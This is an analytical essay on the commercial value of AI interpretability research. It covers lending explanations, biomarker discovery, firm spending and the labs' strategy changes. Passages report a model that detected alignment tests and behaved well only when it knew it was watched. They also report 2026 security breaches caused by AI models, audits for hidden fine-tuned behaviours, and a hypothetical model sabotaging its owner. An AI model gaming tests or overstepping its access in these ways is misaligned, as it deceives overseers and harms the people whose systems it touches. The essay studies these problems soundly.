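Lenders have traditionally used scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. They don't need interpretability research to explain a refusal based on a scorecard. One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 60 points for credit history, 50 for income and 35 for existing debts, and an applicant gets 20, 45 and 10. The shortfalls are 40, 5 and 25, so the refusal notice should name credit history and existing debts.

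More complex models don't give each factor its own points, so lenders use *feature attribution* to estimate how much each input contributed. "Feature" here means an input such as income, not a pattern of activations. A popular method calculates each input's Shapley value by swapping the applicant's details into an average application one at a time and averaging each detail's effect over every possible order of swaps.

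Suppose the average application scores 700. Swapping in this applicant's debts alone lowers the score to 660, the income alone lowers it to 690, and both together lower it to 620. The debts lower the score by 40 points if they go in first and 70 if they go in second, so their contribution is the average, −55. The income lowers it by 10 or 40, so its contribution is −25. Together they account for the whole drop of 80 points. This calculation requires only the ability to run the model, but the answer depends on the starting point. Comparing the applicant with successful applicants instead could produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

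Language models are harder to explain because they can read whole documents. Attribution might show that the words "freelance" and "March" mattered, which wouldn't help an applicant much. The model could write its own explanation, but the lender would break the rule on accuracy if that explanation didn't match how the model reached its decision. A circuit-level account might show whether it matched by tracing how a feature for irregular income led to a refusal. Researchers can't yet do this reliably for a whole loan application, and US lenders don't have to describe the model's internal steps anyway.

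| Type of explanation | What it provides | Whether it would do for a US refusal notice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | An estimate of each input's effect on the score | Usually, if the inputs are factors such as income or debt |
| A model simple enough to read | The exact rule that produced the score | Yes |
| A circuit-level account | The steps inside the model | It would go beyond the requirement, and is rarely complete |
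| The model's own written explanation | Plausible reasons | Only if the lender can show that they are accurate |

Amodei is therefore right that opacity is a legal barrier to letting a language model read the file and decide. But a lender can instead have the model extract facts from the file, such as monthly income and missed payments, and pass them to a scorecard, which makes the decision and provides the reasons for it. This loses anything else useful that the model might have noticed, and the value of that lost information is the most a lender should pay for interpretability that lets the model decide. The model might still misread a payslip, and interpretability might help to find out why, but that would be ordinary debugging.

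A lender might also want to check whether a model has inferred applicants' race from their addresses. Federal pressure to check this weakened in July 2026, when amendments to Regulation B took effect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that the amendments remove the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its effects on a protected group. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and the courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. None of the three main changes the firm lists concerns refusal notices.

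### Models built to be interpretable

Some companies sell models that people can interpret from the start. Equifax, a credit bureau, offers neural networks with built-in constraints, so that an extra missed payment, for example, can't improve someone's score. The constraints make it easier to give sensible reasons for a low score. Zest AI sells lenders machine-learning models along with the reasons for each refusal. Lenders have been paying for explanations like these for years. The products mostly use tables of financial data, and they draw little on research into the internals of language models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that interpretable models can usually match opaque ones on this kind of data.

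Guide Labs, a startup in San Francisco, has tried to build a language model along similar lines. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Before Steerling chooses its next word, it splits its activations into concepts. People named tens of thousands of these before training, and the model found others for itself. Whatever the concepts don't capture goes into a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then a sum:

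score = contributions of the named concepts + contributions of the discovered concepts + contribution of the remainder

Engineers can read each concept's contribution from this sum without training a sparse autoencoder afterwards. These contributions suit a refusal notice better than a circuit does, because the notice has to name factors but needn't explain how they worked. If "irregular income" contributed most to the word "refuse", the lender has a likely reason for the refusal. But the sum doesn't show how the model concluded that the income was irregular, and the remainder may contain information that nobody has named.

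Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, has given lending as an example of where such a model would be useful. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and there is no public sign that any lender uses Steerling to make decisions. Steerling is also small by current standards, so a buyer would give up a lot of ability in exchange for the explanations.

### What regulated firms use instead

Lenders seem to have bought very little, if any, of the newer kind of interpretability. None appears to have said publicly that it uses sparse autoencoders or circuits to explain why it refused credit. Rakuten, the clearest business customer for sparse autoencoders, uses them to find personal data.

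Sellers are more optimistic. In Deloitte's 2025 paper *Looking inside the LLM*, Jonathan Dahlberg of Anthropic predicts that interpretability "will become essential for responsible AI deployment in regulated industries". Anthropic would gain if customers believed this. Deloitte sells advice on AI and lists an Anthropic employee among the paper's contacts. The paper names no bank that chose a model because it was interpretable. It does describe how some financial institutions cope without interpretability by running standard data through the models, using statistics to approximate what happens inside, and restricting the outputs to an acceptable range. Deloitte warns that these black-box methods may give incomplete assurance, but banks already use them.

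Deloitte also expected the AI Act to apply in full by August 2026 and warned companies that it was risky to wait for regulators to clarify everything. Companies that waited anyway got another 16 months to comply with the rules on credit scoring.

Buyers might not care about interpretability because they may not need it for safety. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and that many of the most effective safety measures, such as filtering a model's answers, don't require looking inside it. VentureBeat itself adds that people don't judge most technologies by full transparency, and that what matters is reliability in real conditions. Kapoor was talking about managing risk, but the same point applies to a company deciding what to buy.

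This objection is convincing when the buyer can check the results quickly. A bank that uses AI to detect card fraud will soon hear from customers about payments they didn't make. The objection is less convincing for mortgages, because borrowers may take years to default, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records therefore can't fully show how reliable its refusals are. Lenders also have to tell applicants why they were refused, even if the model is almost always right.

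### How researchers learn from a scientific model

Scientists may want to understand a model because it has learned something they don't know. A model that detects a disease in blood samples, for example, might rely on a sign that no doctor has noticed, and that sign could lead to a cheaper test or a new drug.

Researchers usually begin by probing a model's activations for particular biological properties. They then look for the features that contribute most to the model's predictions and compare them with known biology. This gives them a hypothesis, which they can test with a simpler model, on new patients, or in a laboratory. The activations alone can show what the model relies on, but not whether the model is right about the world.

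Goodfire traces the idea to a study its chief scientist helped write about AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. The researchers extracted chess concepts that seemed to be new and taught them to grandmasters, who then solved related positions better. Chess is convenient for such work because another strong program can check the moves, while findings in biology take longer to check.

### Alzheimer's disease and DNA fragments

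Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to neuroscience, built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights. It trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens of data about human DNA, including the positions of methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente ran Pleiades on these fragments and trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the model's activations. The samples came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis.

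Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers worked out what the classifier was using. Probes accurately recovered each fragment's length and methylation from Pleiades' last layer, but were less accurate about where in the genome the fragment came from. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all of them closely tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

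Fragment length could plausibly reflect disease. DNA wraps around spools of protein, and a fragment made up of the DNA around one spool and a short connecting piece is typically 167 letters long. Shorter fragments may come from cells in which this packaging has gone wrong.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidates. They resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of the samples. They used these 11 to build a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

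The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information in the simple model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
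| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but the intervals overlap so much that a larger test could easily reverse the order. The low end of fragment length's interval is barely better than guessing. The researchers' final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. That might mean the classifier detects something specific to Alzheimer's, or just that it works poorly on new data.

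Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected. For example, if a blood sample sits too long before processing, white blood cells can burst and release long pieces of DNA. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. Until those results arrive, the only support from outside the model is the test on 25 people. When Goodfire announced its funding round, it called the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. In its technical account, Goodfire calls the work an "early proof-of-concept", which fits the evidence much better.

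A cheaper method might have led to the same hypothesis. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours, so a biologist could have tried them on Alzheimer's directly. Prima Mente could also have trimmed all the fragments to the same length and checked whether the classifier got worse. Goodfire's best argument is that interpretability helps scientists decide which of many hypotheses to test first. Here it led to an unexpected one that passed a small test, which is useful even if the hypothesis later fails.

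Prima Mente had a commercial reason to want that service. In a customer story, Goodfire says the company needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate any in the laboratory and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The price isn't public, so the case shows that a company wanted this kind of analysis but not how much it would pay.

A blood test needs only to detect a reliable sign of disease, so it could sell on its accuracy alone. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results from combining Pleiades with leading protein biomarkers. A doctor could use such a test without knowing what Pleiades had detected. Understanding matters more for treatment, because a drug has to act on a cause of the disease. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet,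 reports that Prima Mente also hopes to design drugs.

Discoveries like this one are also hard to own. In a 2012 case about using a blood test to adjust a drug's dose, the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a natural correlation by itself. Now that Goodfire has published the finding, Prima Mente's rivals can measure fragment lengths without paying either company.

### Evo 2 and genetic variants

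The Arc Institute trained its model Evo 2 to predict DNA sequences, using genomes from all the main branches of life. Goodfire worked with the institute to train a sparse autoencoder on the model and compare the autoencoder's features with known biology. They found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for common shapes in proteins, and for viral DNA that had become part of bacterial genomes. The viral feature was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. Features for gene structure worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

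Biologists had already established most of these facts independently, so this is stronger evidence than the Alzheimer's study that the method works, but weaker evidence that anyone will pay for the results. The most striking laboratory success with Arc's Evo models came from using them without interpreting how they work. In 2025 researchers had the models write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked.

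The work on Evo 2 also looks more like a scientific collaboration than a sale. The non-profit institute released the model openly, and several Goodfire employees co-wrote the Evo 2 paper. Goodfire calls the institute a partner, a term that could apply whether or not the institute paid.

Goodfire uses the same word for the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. It says the two aim to find out what genomics models have learned, which might include new signs of disease. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page for potential customers, does advertise results on genetic variants, small differences in DNA that may or may not cause disease. Goodfire claims state-of-the-art predictions for 839,000 variants in ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' judgements about whether variants are harmful. Those judgements provide a much larger outside check than 25 patients do, but they only test whether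 the predictions are correct, not the explanations that come with them. Goodfire has put interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million ClinVar variants in an open database, so any income would have to come from customers who want similar work on their own models.

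## What companies spend and the reasons they give

The public record of sales is too thin to show whether interpretability pays, but companies' spending on it offers some evidence, since a firm that funds research year after year presumably expects something in return. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the third premise of the commercial case, that the firm captures enough of the benefit to cover the cost. The research is cheap by the standards of the companies that do much of it, and their leaders mostly give reasons other than profit for doing it.

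### The cost of the research

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability, the branch that works directly on practical problems, has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people working on it across the whole field. This excludes other kinds of interpretability, such as complete reverse-engineering, so the total for all interpretability is larger.

Author lists roughly indicate team size. Google DeepMind's December 2025 statement of its new strategy has eight authors, and Goodfire's September 2026 study of reward hacking has 18. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 posts on interpretability and 50 on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. If each post appears under only one heading, interpretability accounts for about 15% of the page's 232 posts. But a post may take anywhere from two weeks to two years of work,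 and none of these counts includes computing, which may cost more than the staff.

Even a generous guess at Anthropic's interpretability budget is small relative to its revenue. If 60 researchers each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $60 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the company took in $60 million roughly every eight hours.

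A company that rich can fund the research out of curiosity or conviction, so its spending is weak evidence of the profit it expects. But the research could also pay for itself with a very small gain in revenue. If Anthropic keeps half of any extra revenue after the cost of serving customers, a $60 million programme breaks even when it raises annual revenue by about 0.2%. Nobody could distinguish an effect that small from the effects of new models, price changes and rivals' releases. The third premise could therefore be true of a large laboratory even if nobody there could prove it. For a firm with annual revenue of $50 million, the same programme would cost more than its entire revenue.

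### What Anthropic tells investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Such filings are useful evidence because a company can be sued for misleading investors, though it also wants them to buy its shares.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions safety on its cover in connection with the company's governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally be able to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

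One of those co-founders is Chris Olah, whom Amodei describes as among the first to try to open the "black box" systematically. In an ordinary company, shareholders who thought interpretability was a waste of money could try to replace the managers who paid for it. Anthropic's outside shareholders will find that very hard, and its directors can defend the research on grounds other than profit. So although Anthropic is the large laboratory most closely associated with interpretability, its spending is a poor guide to what a company would do out of commercial self-interest.

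Mowshowitz follows AI safety and has strong views on interpretability, but none of the ten main takeaways from his close reading of the filing is about interpretability. He says that Anthropic mentions existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future, only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

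That contrasts with Amodei's hope in 2025 that interpretability would give Anthropic a unique advantage. Mowshowitz chose his takeaways for readers who already knew the company, so they can't show how much the filing covers interpretability. But they suggest that Anthropic expects investors to care more about how fast its models improve than about how well anyone understands them. Lawyers may also have influenced the filing's emphasis, since much of any S-1 is cautious boilerplate.

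Revenue would be difficult to attribute to interpretability. Customers pay for access to Claude, and the price covers everything that went into the model. A bank that chose Claude because it trusted Anthropic's safety research would look the same in the company's accounts as one that chose Claude because it writes good code. Even a survey that found many customers chose Claude for the safety research wouldn't show how much interpretability contributed, because a reputation for safety also depends on testing, data protection and how a model treats harmful requests. A separate charge for explanations or internal monitoring would be much better evidence.

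### Goodfire's rising price

Goodfire doesn't sell a chatbot, so its success should depend more directly on demand for interpretability. It raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

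These figures are prices for all or part of the company, not its earnings. A startup's valuation is normally the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. If the $1.25 billion included the new money, as such figures usually do, investors paid $150 million for 12% of Goodfire. They may have paid that even if they thought it would probably fail. An investor who saw a 10% chance of the company becoming worth $20 billion, and a 90% chance of it becoming worth nothing, would value it at $2 billion on average. A price of $1.25 billion might then look reasonable, depending on how long the investor had to wait.

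New investors in a startup also usually receive preferred shares. If someone later buys the company for a low price, the holders of these shares get their money back before the founders and employees get anything. This protection makes a preferred share worth more than an ordinary one, so a valuation that applies its price to every share is somewhat too high. And investors were paying high prices for many kinds of AI startups in these years, so some of the increase may have little to do with interpretability.

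Goodfire's valuation shows that investors with a lot of money at stake thought interpretability might become a very large business, which is stronger evidence than a prediction from someone with nothing to lose. It doesn't show that Goodfire's tools beat cheaper black-box methods, which is the second premise, or that customers pay enough to cover what the tools cost.

Revenue would be a better test. Rakuten's monitor and the work for Prima Mente are signs of real demand, but they don't show whether Goodfire's income covers its costs. Goodfire now offers versions of Silico for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. It is a young company selling to several markets at once, so it is probably still finding out which will pay the most.

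### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. They discussed a possible partnership as well as a purchase. According to the article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher.

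A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times investors' February valuation of Goodfire. OpenAI could have had good reasons to pay it even if Goodfire had no other customers. A company that feared a $100 billion loss from a future failure of its models could rationally spend $5 billion to make that loss five percentage points less likely. OpenAI would also have gained experienced researchers and kept them from its competitors, one of which already owned part of Goodfire. But considering a purchase commits a company to nothing, so it is much weaker evidence of Goodfire's value than a completed sale would be.

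The breaches were also an odd reason for the talks, because OpenAI's explanation of them relied mainly on what its models had written. The company may have expected to need other evidence next time, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has turned out to be harder to monitor.

In November 2026 OpenAI found a cheaper way to use Goodfire's expertise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI calls the evaluations independent, and its protocols cover publication and disclosure periods, which suggests that at least some findings are meant for outside readers. The arrangement gives Goodfire a chance to try its methods on models that outsiders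 can't normally examine, and to tell other customers that OpenAI trusts it to do so.

Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI's models, has taken money from OpenAI's main rival and has discussed selling itself to OpenAI. If it still hopes for a sale or a large contract, it has a reason not to annoy OpenAI. The assessment protocols do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has evidently seen that such problems can arise.

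### Why Google DeepMind changed its strategy

While investors were paying more for interpretability, some of the best-known researchers in the field were losing confidence in its original goal. Smith and colleagues say that the Google DeepMind team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. The team still felt far from a near-complete understanding of a model, for several technical reasons. The error in sparse autoencoders' approximations showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model to learn what it does, other parts often compensate and hide the effect. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use other software as they work, so an explanation of one step covers little of what they do.

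The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged its progress by how accurately the features rebuilt an activation and how few features this took. Both measures improved, but nobody knew what that meant for the tool's usefulness. The researchers learned far more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as classifying unfamiliar text, and the results were mostly poor. They concluded that the technique was good for discovering unexpected things inside a model but not useful enough to justify what the field was investing in it. Their conclusion is more credible because they had put a year of their own work into the technique.

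The team now asks researchers to test their ideas on a *proxy task*, a measurable job that stands in for a real goal. For example, researchers who want to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test can try to suppress that behaviour in a current model that has the same fault. The team asks them to start with the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to invent something more complicated only if those fail. It also aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could show whether an idea is useful.

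The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests showed that the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations for awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, worked no better. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective than complicated methods.

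This example makes a stronger case for white-box methods than most of the steering products did. A false score of 0% could lead a company to release a model with a serious fault. The obvious black-box remedy is to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, but this is very difficult and will probably get harder. Some of the 8% might be a side effect of the steering, and Smith and colleagues consider such side effects one of the main difficulties in this kind of work. Still, the researchers got a useful warning cheaply, with only a partial understanding of the model. If most of the commercial value lies in methods like this, a company can get it without paying for the ambitious research.

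The team gives safety reasons for the change. Its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out well. It wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Still, a manager who cared only about profit might have asked for many of the same things, such as clear tests, trying cheap methods first and ending projects early if they aren't working.

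Some safety researchers objected that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance how their work will be used. Newton could not have written a plausible plan for the uses of mechanics, let alone one that produced results in ten years. Smith and colleagues accept that curiosity can lead to important insights and don't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop. They call it "one bet among several" and think the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on something else. Some researchers at OpenAI continued to argue for ambitious reverse-engineering, so the large laboratories have not all taken the same approach.

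### Why Anthropic changed its strategy

A year later, on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar change but gave different reasons. DeepMind's researchers had stressed their disappointment with earlier work, whereas Lindsey stresses new demand. He says Anthropic needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. He also expects black-box monitoring to become less reliable.

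The security incidents of 2026 created a need for what he calls forensic investigation, and for public explanations that people can follow. These investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, a question that suits his team. A company whose model has broken into strangers' computers also has a commercial reason to find out, because customers and officials will want to know whether it could happen again.

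This is the clearest sign so far that the firm itself earns a return on the research, which helps protect sales of its main product. But the investigations provide only modest support for Lindsey's case. The evidence from inside Claude Mythos 5 was inconclusive, and Anthropic put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. For now, the argument depends on a forecast that this reasoning and these answers will become less reliable as evidence. The forecast is reasonable, and a company would be unwise to wait for it to come true before developing an alternative.

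Anthropic's team still does basic science, including research on how models think and how training on one thing changes their behaviour elsewhere. But it now favours projects that should affect safety work soon, and these are also the most likely to help the company while it can still benefit from being first. Google DeepMind's change of direction has a similar effect. Both teams have moved towards research whose benefits a firm can capture, though their reasons have little to do with commercial gain.

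### The argument that the field had little to show

Outsiders had criticised the field's returns before either team changed course. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort and generous funding had produced very little of practical use. They described a series of methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months working out how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, answered multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when they changed the format of the questions.

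Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought the failures had a common cause. A large model takes up an enormous amount of computer memory, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly everything in the model. They thought researchers should study models from the top down, just as scientists predict the weather without following each molecule of air. Researchers would start with a concept such as honesty and look for the overall pattern of activations that goes with it. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he had a stake in the argument. The approach still involves looking inside models, so a company that accepted the whole critique would still have reasons to do so.

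The criticism of the field's record holds up well, and DeepMind's researchers conceded much of it seven months later. The argument from model size is less persuasive as a commercial objection. An engineer who wants to know why a model invents links needs only a short explanation of that fault, not of the whole model. Whether such an explanation exists depends on the fault and can't be determined from the model's size. But the argument is a strong reason to doubt that a "brain scan" could find almost every problem.

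### Cammarata's case for optimism

Many of the field's expensive methods exist because researchers believed that individual neurons made no sense. Cammarata's essay of October 2026, which drew both praise and scepticism from other researchers, challenges that belief. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, published the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons could be explained, even by the most generous measure. He now puts the figure at about 90% for Qwen3-32B, and he thinks about another 7% of the units have two related jobs.

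He attributes the earlier results partly to weak tools and partly to flaws in the models. His most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer seemed to consist almost entirely of meaningless mixtures. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated concepts together instead.

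When a neuron seems to have unrelated functions, Cammarata thinks each one usually grew out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who hadn't watched it develop.

If he is right, interpretability could become much cheaper, especially if AI agents can run most of the experiments on neurons. That would make the third premise easier to satisfy, and it may be why Altman was interested. Goodfire employs Cammarata and would benefit from the same conclusion, so it matters that Shone and Dunlap, who worked in an Anthropic research programme, reached similar conclusions. In a companion piece, they found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and that neurons could help an auditor discover behaviours hidden in a model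 by fine-tuning.

Even if his rough percentages hold up, knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how neurons work together. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, which makes about 3.3 million units. A person reading one label per second without stopping would need 38 days to read them all, and would still have to work out why the model gave a particular customer a wrong answer. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection still holds in a weaker form, and how strong it is now depends on how well AI agents can search the labels.

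A company that already has labelled examples of harmful text would gain little by using a model's neurons to detect it, since classifiers trained on those examples usually detect it better.

### Motives other than a better product

Anthropic might fund interpretability even if nobody there expected it to improve Claude, most obviously because its founders worry about what advanced AI could do. In his 2025 essay, Amodei calls finding out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance", and the reasons he gives are mainly about danger. Such statements are easy to make, but Anthropic has also given away methods that its rivals can use and published findings that made its own models look worse. Real concern could explain these actions, but they also help the company's reputation, so they can't show which motive is stronger.

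Anthropic treats interpretability as part of its public image. On its research page, the company says it is working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". The Golden Gate demonstration had no practical use, but it made a technical result easy for anyone to understand and enjoy. Officials may also be more willing to believe a company with this reputation when it gives its account of an incident, though the value of that trust would be hard to measure.

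Recruitment could matter more than any of this. Some talented people want to work on AI safety and would hesitate to join a company that only built chatbots. If 1,000 employees each accepted $200,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere because they admired the company's research, the company would save $200 million a year, more than three times the cost of the imaginary programme of 60 researchers. These numbers are invented, and interpretability would account for only part of the saving, but the research could pay for itself this way even if no engineer used the results.

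Interpretability research may also train people for other work. Smith and colleagues say that the habits of interpretability researchers, such as testing several explanations for a puzzling behaviour and trying to prove each one wrong, carry over to problems outside the field. Someone who has spent two years doing this will probably be useful when a training run goes wrong. The company keeps that benefit only as long as it keeps the employee, which may not be long. Cammarata, for example, moved from OpenAI to Goodfire.

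*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 LessWrong post written under the name plex, gives a more suspicious account. It suggests that the United States spent so much on going to the Moon partly because the same technology could deliver missiles to Soviet cities, while the scientists could think of themselves as taking part in a great adventure. Similarly, the post suggests, interpretability may have come to dominate safety research because it helps laboratories build more powerful models, while the researchers believe they are making AI safer.

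The analogy doesn't require anyone to be lying, since researchers and the managers who pay them can want different things. But it fits the record only loosely. If laboratories had been funding interpretability to make their models more capable, they should have had more to show for it by 2024. Steering did worse than prompting, sparse autoencoders disappointed the team that had spent a year on them, and other firms got the best-documented benefits for designing new models. The explanation has become more plausible since then, as companies have begun to use readings of models' internals to train models and debug their data.

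Recruitment and reputation are captured returns, because a rival can't gain them by copying a published method. A company that funded interpretability for these reasons could fully satisfy the third premise. But it would have less reason to care whether the tools worked, and might prefer a striking demonstration to a dull one that fixed a fault. Funding that comes from the founders' convictions is more likely to survive disappointing results, and the arrangements in the Anthropic filing should keep that company's founders in a strong position after it sells its shares.

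## Whether companies will fund the research the public needs

A company whose founders believe in interpretability may fund it for years without asking whether it pays, but governments and charities can't rely on every AI company having such founders. Companies acting out of ordinary self-interest may do too little of the research, and may do the wrong kind. The second problem is more serious, and a general subsidy would do little to fix it.

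### Why firms may spend too little

When a laboratory publishes a useful method, its rivals benefit without paying. The laboratory weighs the cost only against its own gain, so it spends less than would be best for the industry as a whole. In the earlier example of a $10 million fault, the only choice was between funding one programme and funding none. A real laboratory can choose how much to spend, which makes it possible to estimate the shortfall.

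Suppose that when someone spends *X* million dollars a year on published research, each of five firms gains 4√*X* million dollars. The square root means that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A firm acting alone will spend until an extra dollar earns it only a dollar:

2/√*X* = 1, so *X* = 4

The other four firms can use the results, so they spend nothing. If the five acted together, they would count the benefit to all of them and continue until

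10/√*X* = 1, so *X* = 100

Companies acting in their own interest therefore spend $4 million on research, when $100 million would have been best for the industry, even without counting the benefit to the public.

Under the same invented figures, a grant can replace a firm's spending without adding any research. If a government pays for $3 million of this research, the firm that was going to spend $4 million now needs to spend only $1 million, and the total doesn't change. A grant of $20 million adds only $16 million, because the firm stops spending altogether. A funder can therefore add more research by paying for work that no firm would have funded, or by spending far more than the firms would have.

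Real laboratories have reasons to spend more than the firms in this example. Much of what a laboratory learns applies only to its own model, so a rival that copies the method must still do the work of applying it to a different model. The laboratory that invents a method can also use it for months before anyone else does. Laboratories also need expert staff to use what their rivals publish, and publishing their own research helps them hire those experts.

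A vendor can also reduce the shortfall by selling to several laboratories. In the example, $100 million of research is worth $40 million a year to each firm, so a vendor could do the research, charge each firm $25 million and make a profit. But it would have to stop firms that hadn't paid from using the results, so it would publish less. Goodfire is the obvious candidate, though its largest potential customers can hire their own researchers. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, rival laboratories would have had good reason to stop showing it their models.

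These forces are strongest for tools with quick and obvious uses, such as probes, and weaker for basic science, whose benefits are widespread and hard to trace. In the 2024 discussion of *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, one commenter argued that organisations neglect such work and that people often do it as "a labor of love". Another replied that successful companies often have leaders who invest years ahead, which is true of Anthropic. But the laboratories' recent changes in strategy suggest that even committed leaders now want results sooner.

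### Common errors and rare disasters

A tool has *average-case value* if it reduces the errors a model makes in ordinary use. It provides *worst-case assurance* if it gives people good reason to believe that a rare and severe failure won't happen. Companies have a clear reason to buy tools with average-case value, but a tool that is excellent at reducing ordinary errors may provide no worst-case assurance.

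For example, suppose a model's everyday mistakes cost a firm $20 million a year. A $2 million tool removes 30% of these losses, on top of what testing already removes. It saves $6 million, so the firm should buy it. Now suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that the same model would sabotage its owner's systems in some situation that nobody has tested. The tool's makers designed it for everyday mistakes, and it would detect this tendency only 10% of the time. It never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the model has the tendency is now

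(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The firm has saved $4 million after costs but has learned almost nothing about the danger. To bring the chance down to 0.1%, it would need a tool that detects such tendencies about 98% of the time. It would also need to know that the tool was that good, and finding planted faults wouldn't prove it.

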